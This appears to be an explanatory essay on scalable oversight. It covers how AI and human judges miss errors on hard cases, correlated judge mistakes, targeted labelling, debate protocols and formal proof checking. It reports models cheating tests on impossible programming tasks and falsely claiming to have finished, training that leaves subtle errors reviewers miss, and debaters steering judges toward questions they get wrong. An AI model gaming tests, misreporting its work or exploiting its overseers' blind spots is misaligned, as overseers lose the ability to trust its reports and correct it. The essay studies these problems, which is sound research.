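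AI judges have similar weaknesses. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

The judges rejected correct solutions more often as the problems became harder. They tended to work out their own answer first and compare it with the solution they were judging, so a judge that got the problem wrong often rejected a correct one. On hard problems, 39% of these false rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own working.

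How well judges spotted wrong solutions depended mainly on which model had written them, and difficulty had no consistent effect. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the gap does not merely reflect strong models failing on different problems. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made arithmetic errors, while strong models made a mistake early and then reasoned consistently from it.

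This matters for reinforcement learning, where the factor J scales the training signal. Even if a judge accepts every right solution, J can be no higher than the share of wrong solutions it rejects. That limit is 0.68 for a judge that rejects 68% of wrong solutions and 0.17 for one that rejects 17%. A verifier that gives a good signal early in training may therefore give a poor one later, because the model it judges has improved.

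A more capable judge does not necessarily solve the problem. As the judges' own ability increased, their accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, their accuracy was below 50%. The judges in this study are weak by current standards, so the exact figures are out of date. But the finding that stronger models' errors are harder to detect also held for reasoning models and for a much larger judge.

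### Nine judges with two votes

Developers often combine several AI judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using nine models from seven companies. In the main test, the judges had to decide for 1,000 pairs of sentences whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that 100 people chose most often counted as correct.

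If k judges' mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation (ρ) between the judges' mistakes was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise the equivalent number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%.

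All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of these unanimous answers were wrong. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the error rate would have been about 0.02%. Mistakes were only slightly more similar between judges from the same company than between judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more similar, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped.

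Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer key was itself a majority vote. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain them. On sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli also tested the judges on pairs of answers with a more objective key, where they were worth 2.0. People share mistakes too, though less often. By a rough estimate, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

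Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data for online shops, and these were worth 2.6 independent judges. That panel still did better than any single judge, so combining judges can help even when they share many of their mistakes.

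The earlier calculation that 268 labels give a 95% reliable majority at q = 0.55 assumes that judges make mistakes independently. If their mistakes have a correlation of only 0.05, 268 labels are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and a majority of 19 is right about 67% of the time.

### When more honest feedback makes things worse

The table shows how often the majority of independent judges is right on a question with two options.

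| Honest accuracy q | 1 judge | 5 judges | 25 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 75% | 90% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 0.55 | 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 0.375 | 37.5% | 28% | 10% | 0.5% |

A handful of judges is usually enough for a reliable majority when q is well above one half, as with the Python programs. When q is close to one half, as for the non-experts without help, a reliable majority takes many labels and is still easy to overturn.

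When q is below one half, honest judges produce the wrong majority on their own, so an adversary who wants the wrong answer doesn't need to corrupt any labels. Collecting more labels makes the result worse, as in the last row, which uses the participants' accuracy on questions that the model got wrong. Random errors help slightly in this case. At q = 0.375, flipping 20% of the labels at random raises the share of correct labels from 37.5% to 42.5%.

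Average accuracy can hide questions that most judges get wrong. Kohli's judges were right about 68% of the time on average, but the panel's answer was wrong on 28% of the sentence pairs. People who score 55% on a set of hard questions may be right 80% of the time on half of them and 30% on the rest. Collecting more labels for each question would make the majority answer more accurate on the first half and less accurate on the second, and you can't tell from the labels alone which majorities are wrong.

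The damage also depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. The clinicians approved 56% of the wrong medical answers, so a dataset labelled by their majority verdict would usually mark a wrong answer as right. But they approved 92% of the right answers. If they acted as the verifier in reinforcement learning, J would be 0.92 − 0.56 = 0.36, and training would favour right answers on average. It would still favour any particular kind of wrong answer that they approved more than 92% of the time. The two rates come from different questions, so they do not show that the clinicians would prefer the right answer to a wrong one on the same question.

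### Training for approval

So far the errors have stayed the same and only the judges have varied. In training, the judges' verdicts also affect which errors the model makes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training a model for human approval leaves it with the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. They are concerned about plans to let AI agents do a growing share of the research on making future AI systems safe.

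The argument starts from tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a test of a model's honesty implies about its behaviour in real use. Reviewers penalise the errors they notice in such work and reward work whose errors they miss. Training therefore removes the noticeable errors first, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

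Suppose that out of 1,000 pieces of work, 100 contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 100 contain a subtle one, which they catch 10% of the time. If the developer keeps only the approved work, 10 obvious and 90 subtle errors remain. The share of flawed work falls from 20% to 11%, but in a second review, reviewers would catch only 18% of the remaining errors, compared with 50% in the first. A developer who judged quality by the number of errors found would think the work had improved much more than it had.

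Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why errors could be harder to find in research done by AI agents than in research done by people. An agent may make mistakes that would not occur to a person, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to check, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

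The errors may also be correlated. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe are strong evidence if they are independent, but much weaker evidence if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption. Kohli's nine judges had the same problem. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in this field a developer might release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

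### How strong is the evidence?

Bowkis and colleagues make an argument but report no new experiment. They cite developers' reports that models misbehave more on harder tasks. On impossible programming tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are evidence that errors are common on such tasks, but they don't measure how hard the errors are to notice.

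Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss more of the errors made by stronger models. This finding comes closest to testing whether training for approval makes errors harder to catch. It is consistent with that claim, but the models differ in much more than how long they trained for approval. The experiments with non-experts and clinicians show that honest reviewers can miss most of the errors in a set of answers, but not that training makes this worse.

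There is a good case against the pessimistic conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current models' research are fairly easy to catch, and that models often reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning. Many difficult tasks are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Similarly, programmers could identify nearly all the buggy programs that had fooled GPT-4. AI judges can also help. On the medical answers, o3-mini, a model from early 2025, found 78% of the flaws, compared with 44% for a clinician.

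This reply is convincing for tasks with a decisive test. It is weaker for tasks that depend on judgment, where errors seem easy to catch because people only know about the ones they caught. Even in programming, a test may not check the part that matters. When programmers reviewed written explanations that gave the right verdict on a program for faulty reasons, the second reviewer identified the same fault as the first only 26% of the time, although some of the explanations may have contained more than one fault.

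A direct test of the argument would train a model on non-experts' approval and have experts count its errors before and after training. Bowkis and colleagues propose research on tasks suited to this test, which are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else. If they are right, the total number of errors might fall during training, but non-experts would notice a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

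## How can overseers protect the hardest cases?

Overseers can measure errors separately on hard cases, spend their most reliable judgments there, leave doubtful cases out of training, or break hard questions into easier ones. Each method has worked in some experiments, but most need a trusted answer to some hard question, and frontier tasks may not have one. Formal proof checking avoids most of this problem, but it works only for tasks that people can state formally.

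### Measuring errors by difficulty

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels, 200 of them on one hard kind of case. If all 200 are wrong and the others are right, the labels are 98% accurate overall and 0% accurate on the hard cases. An auditor who rechecks 300 labels at random will find about six errors, the same number that 2% uniform noise would produce. If the auditor instead rechecks 50 of the labels on hard cases, all 50 will be wrong.

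An auditor who finds no errors in n random checks can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate of 5% therefore takes about 60 clean checks in each difficulty band. An auditor sampling at random from the whole dataset would need about 3,000 checks to get 60 from a band that makes up 2% of it.

These numbers apply only if honest labels would nearly all be right. If honest judges are right only 55% of the time, the auditor has to find out whether slightly more or slightly less than half of the labels are right. Distinguishing 55% accuracy from 50% takes almost 1,100 checks against trusted answers, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. An audit can therefore detect total corruption of a hard band with a small number of checks, but needs far more to detect the few flips that overturn a majority.

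Corruption can also make it harder to sort cases into bands by difficulty. If every label on a hard case is wrong, the votes look unanimous, and an auditor who sorts cases by disagreement will class it as easy. The auditor needs a measure that the corrupt judges cannot influence, such as the votes of a separate panel or the time experts take to judge each case. The auditor could also use how often a model solves a task, but this finds cases where the model is uncertain, which people may judge easily.

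A judge's error rate can differ greatly between difficulty bands. Gupta and Joshi report that one AI judge in the study by Zhou and colleagues rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. Averages can also hide what training does to a model. In another study they survey, three models trained on their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

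Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers report false positives and false negatives separately, measure both on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and break results down by problem and category. Grouping the results by difficulty would be a natural addition.

### Sending the hard comparisons to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty et al., 2025) describes a way of directing human effort to the comparisons that an AI judge is most likely to get wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair of answers, and a reward model learns from these labels. The method keeps the labels that the reward model strongly supports and automatically flips those it strongly contradicts. People label the pairs next to the flipped ones, where the reward model is less decisive. The next round of training counts each human label four times and leaves out some of the doubtful pairs that nobody has checked.

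On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. Human labels on randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy far less. On the first dataset, it took about 16 random labels to match the benefit of one targeted label.

However, the experiment assumed that the human labels were right. The original labels contained many errors, which were mixed in with the hard pairs that the method sends to people. So the experimenters trained a reward model on all the human labels, flipped those it disagreed with (25% in the first dataset and 20% in the second), and treated the result as the truth. The flipped labels did produce better models, at least according to an AI judge. But the accuracy figures show how well targeting works when people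 make no mistakes, and real annotators make many of their mistakes on the hard pairs.

Like active learning, targeting gives each corrupted label more influence. If human labels make up 6% of a dataset, an adversary who turns a tenth of them from right to wrong changes only 0.6% of all labels, but at q = 0.55 that is enough to overturn the majority on the targeted pairs. The method is much safer if the pairs are hard for GPT-4o but easy for people.

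### Which problems deserve a trusted label?

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that when a developer can get true answers for only some problems, using them on those where the model is least certain often fails. In their experiments, a model answers each problem eight times, and its most common answer serves as the label. Training on these labels helps at first, but when the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common, and the model's accuracy eventually collapses.

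The experimenters supplied true answers for 20% of the problems and compared ways to choose those problems. One method measures how much a true answer would change the training signal. It calculates the advantages of the eight answers twice, first with the majority answer as the label and then with the true answer, and takes the distance between the two lists. The distance is zero if the majority answer is right. If five answers share the same mistake, the distance is 2.8 when the other three are also wrong and 5.7 when they are right. The method therefore favours problems that the model can solve but usually gets wrong by making the same mistake.

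The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks and on logic puzzles for Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters.

| Problems with true answers | Maths, 4B | Logic, 4B | Logic, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 26.3 | 9.4 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 32.2 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| 20%, where the model's answers vary most | 31.5 | 12.8 | 29.8 |
| 20%, where the model gives its answers the lowest probability | 32.7 | 12.8 | 17.8 |
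| 20%, where the true answer changes the signal most | 35.0 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 37.1 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| All | 41.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |

Choosing the problems the model was least certain about was sometimes worse than choosing at random. Training still collapsed when the experimenters restricted both methods to problems whose majority answer was wrong. An uncertain model may spread its answers over many different mistakes, which do little harm, while a confident mistake shared across its answers keeps reinforcing itself.

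A developer cannot calculate how much a true answer would change the signal without already having that answer. CARE approximates the calculation with small classifiers, which learn from the problems labelled so far to predict which majority answers are wrong and how much a correction would matter. CARE also discards problems whose majority answer looks unreliable and whose correction seems less valuable, which explains how it can outperform the exact calculation.

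Targeting did not always help. On maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, choosing the problems with the largest change in signal scored 22.8, no better than the 22.9 from random choice, although CARE reached 25.7. The experiments also used problems with known answers. On a frontier task, the developer would have to pay a judge for each true answer, and the judge may be barely reliable.

A small amount of trusted feedback may also not be enough when a verifier has a flaw the model can exploit. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier at every tenth training step was enough for models that had merely stopped improving. But preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

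### Leaving doubtful cases out

Developers can also drop the cases they cannot label reliably. Wang and colleagues trained some models only on the 20% of maths problems with true answers, and others on those problems plus the remaining 80% with majority answers. The models trained only on the 20% did better, whichever simple method had chosen those problems. For the four-billion-parameter model, CARE used true answers for 20% of problems and majority answers for another 25%, and left out the remaining 55%.

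This works only if what a model learns from the remaining cases carries over to the hard ones. The logic puzzles provide a small test. The training set included puzzles with three to seven characters. After training with true answers, the four-billion-parameter model solved 85% of new puzzles with seven characters and 75% of puzzles with eight, a size it had not trained on. Before training, it had solved under 1% of the puzzles with eight.

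Hase, Bansal and colleagues found similar results with science and trivia questions in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). Models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The researchers also point out that hard data usually has more label errors, so easy data can be the better choice even for a developer who cares mainly about hard questions.

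A model can't learn a distinction from easy cases if it appears only in hard ones, such as a long proof with a single wrong sign. Leaving out the hard cases removes the corrupted labels, but it also removes the only direct evidence about that distinction.

A related approach is to train a stronger model on a weak supervisor's labels, in the hope that it won't learn the supervisor's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The students usually became more accurate than their supervisors, but they also learned many of the supervisors' mistakes. In one typical setting, the supervisor was wrong on about 40% of cases. The student disagreed with roughly 10% of the right labels and agreed with roughly 70% of the wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 34% of all cases, and it repeated its supervisor's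 mistake on about 28% of all cases.

Random errors would mostly average out, but a supervisor's errors on hard cases tend to follow a pattern that the student can learn. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with fewer of the supervisor's errors. But their supervisors were small models, and a model may learn people's mistakes more easily because people wrote so much of its training text.

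Bowkis and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it learns to design better ones. To check whether it had, somebody would have to judge the new tests, which people could not do reliably in the first place. The alternative is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the training would work, and nobody has one yet.

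### Breaking a hard question into easier ones

Debate is a proposal from 2018 for making judgments easier. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, each pointing out flaws in the other's case, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The debaters are meant to narrow the dispute to one small question that the judge can answer.

Debate helps some judges and may harm others. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate. In that comparison, debate had the highest success rate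 for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

Splitting a question into parts also creates more places for errors. If an answer depends on ten sub-claims and a judge has a 95% chance of being right about each, the judge has only about a 60% chance of getting all ten right, assuming independent mistakes. Theorists therefore look for arguments that do not depend on every part being right.

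*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into the rules. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice, the first debater, says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, has about a one in four chance of exposing a false sub-claim by picking one of the 66 at random. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers qualify, a single false one overturns the result, and Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

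The debate can continue inside the chosen sub-claim until it reaches something a person can judge. With three such levels and a one in four chance at each, Bob finds a false claim in at least 1 of every 64 attempts on average. About 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of finding one, even though the full argument could contain 970,299 (99³) claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions can do much better.

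Other researchers drop the second debater, so they don't have to assume that one of the two is honest. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) considers tasks whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers changed. A wrong result would then require many false answers, so a checker needs only a sample of them. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of judgments the checker needs by returning the model to an earlier state between questions, so that it cannot adapt its answers to earlier ones. In a test with an image classifier in place of a human judge, the checker needed about 76 judgments, even for a computation that used 67 million.

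The condition in Chen and colleagues' work suits hard cases because it applies wherever the wrong answers fall, so an adversary who stays below the limit gains nothing by concentrating them. But on a frontier task, judges might be wrong about far more than a small share of the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if people's mistakes are independent, but not if most people make the same mistake.

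Proofs about debate mainly protect against a dishonest AI, not against mistaken judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as correct by definition. If most people would answer a sub-question wrongly, an honest debater has to defend the wrong answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists sufficiently reliable human judgment among its assumptions, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) leaves systematic human error to future protocols.

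### Arguments that survive wrong answers

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposes a way to relax this assumption. Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

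Bob will use this power where it hurts Alice most, so she can win only with an argument that would survive any set of human errors up to that size. If the whole argument depends on one answer to a borderline question, Bob marks that question and wins. If Alice has several independent lines of argument, he may not be able to mark enough questions to break them all.

A rule that covers every possible question is too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to decide whether to mark each question. The copy returns to the same starting state every time, which keeps its decisions consistent. The overseer tests it on sample questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. A weakness of this approach is that the copy has to work out much of its strategy in advance. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is unsure how much of it would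 hold for real debaters.

The proposal depends on which questions the fraction is measured on. Judges might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can choose unusual ones. If half of the debaters' questions come from that 1%, the judges are wrong half the time. Irving recognises this problem and does not claim to have solved it. Corrupted labels are harmful because of a similar concentration of errors, but here the debaters cause it by choosing questions that judges already get wrong.

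In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. He also gave an example in which the allowance is far too generous. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular computer program ever stops, and ε is a share of all possible programs. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can mark them all, and Alice has little chance unless she can prove her claim directly.

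Irving replied with two suggestions. For some questions, a larger team of experts with more time can give better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judges' answers provides some evidence about ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until debate stops being useful for the work they need, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what is practical rather than what is safe. He did not address the example about programs in his reply.

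The first suggestion works best on the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can record those questions, which Irving notes are always available, and have experts answer a sample again. This audit of the hardest band would reveal whether debaters had steered the judges towards questions they tend to get wrong, but only where the experts are more reliable than the judges. If both make the same mistake, their agreement would make ε look smaller than it is.

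Even accurate answers to the sub-questions may be hard to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system's safety is made up of uncertain, related findings, while existing protocols assume that the parts are easy to combine. Some sub-questions will also still require judgment, and experts will disagree on them. Breaking up the task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

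### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can sometimes replace the judge. When a proof is written in the language Lean, a small program checks every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of Lean, far more than a person could check by reading. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that further computer checks also confirmed it.

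The difficulty of a proof like this no longer affects how it is judged. The checker applies the same rules to subtle and obvious steps, so an invalid step fails however persuasive it is, and a corrupt reviewer cannot influence the result.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they mean. This is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have studied for more than a century. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function lies on a particular line, apart from a known set of exceptions. People need to check only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, not the 17 million lines.

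For less familiar problems, such mistakes are common. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems. It reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some statements were impossible to prove. Others were empty, so proving them established nothing of interest. For example, any statement about every number that is both below 3 and above 5 is true, because no such number exists.

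Lean can also supply rewards. In one method Gupta and Joshi describe, a model's most common answer to a problem earns a reward only if a Lean proof confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with true answers. But a program first has to translate each problem and answer into Lean, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right. Since the checker rejects invalid proofs, most of the errors presumably came from the translation. If the translator keeps making the same mistake, a model could learn to exploit it, as it could with a flaw in any other verifier.

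Many frontier tasks have no agreed formal statement. A computer can check whether a program meets its specification, but it can't check whether an experiment on a model's honesty reveals how the model will behave in real use. Somebody would first have to define honest behaviour precisely enough for a proof, and judging that definition may be as hard as judging the experiment.
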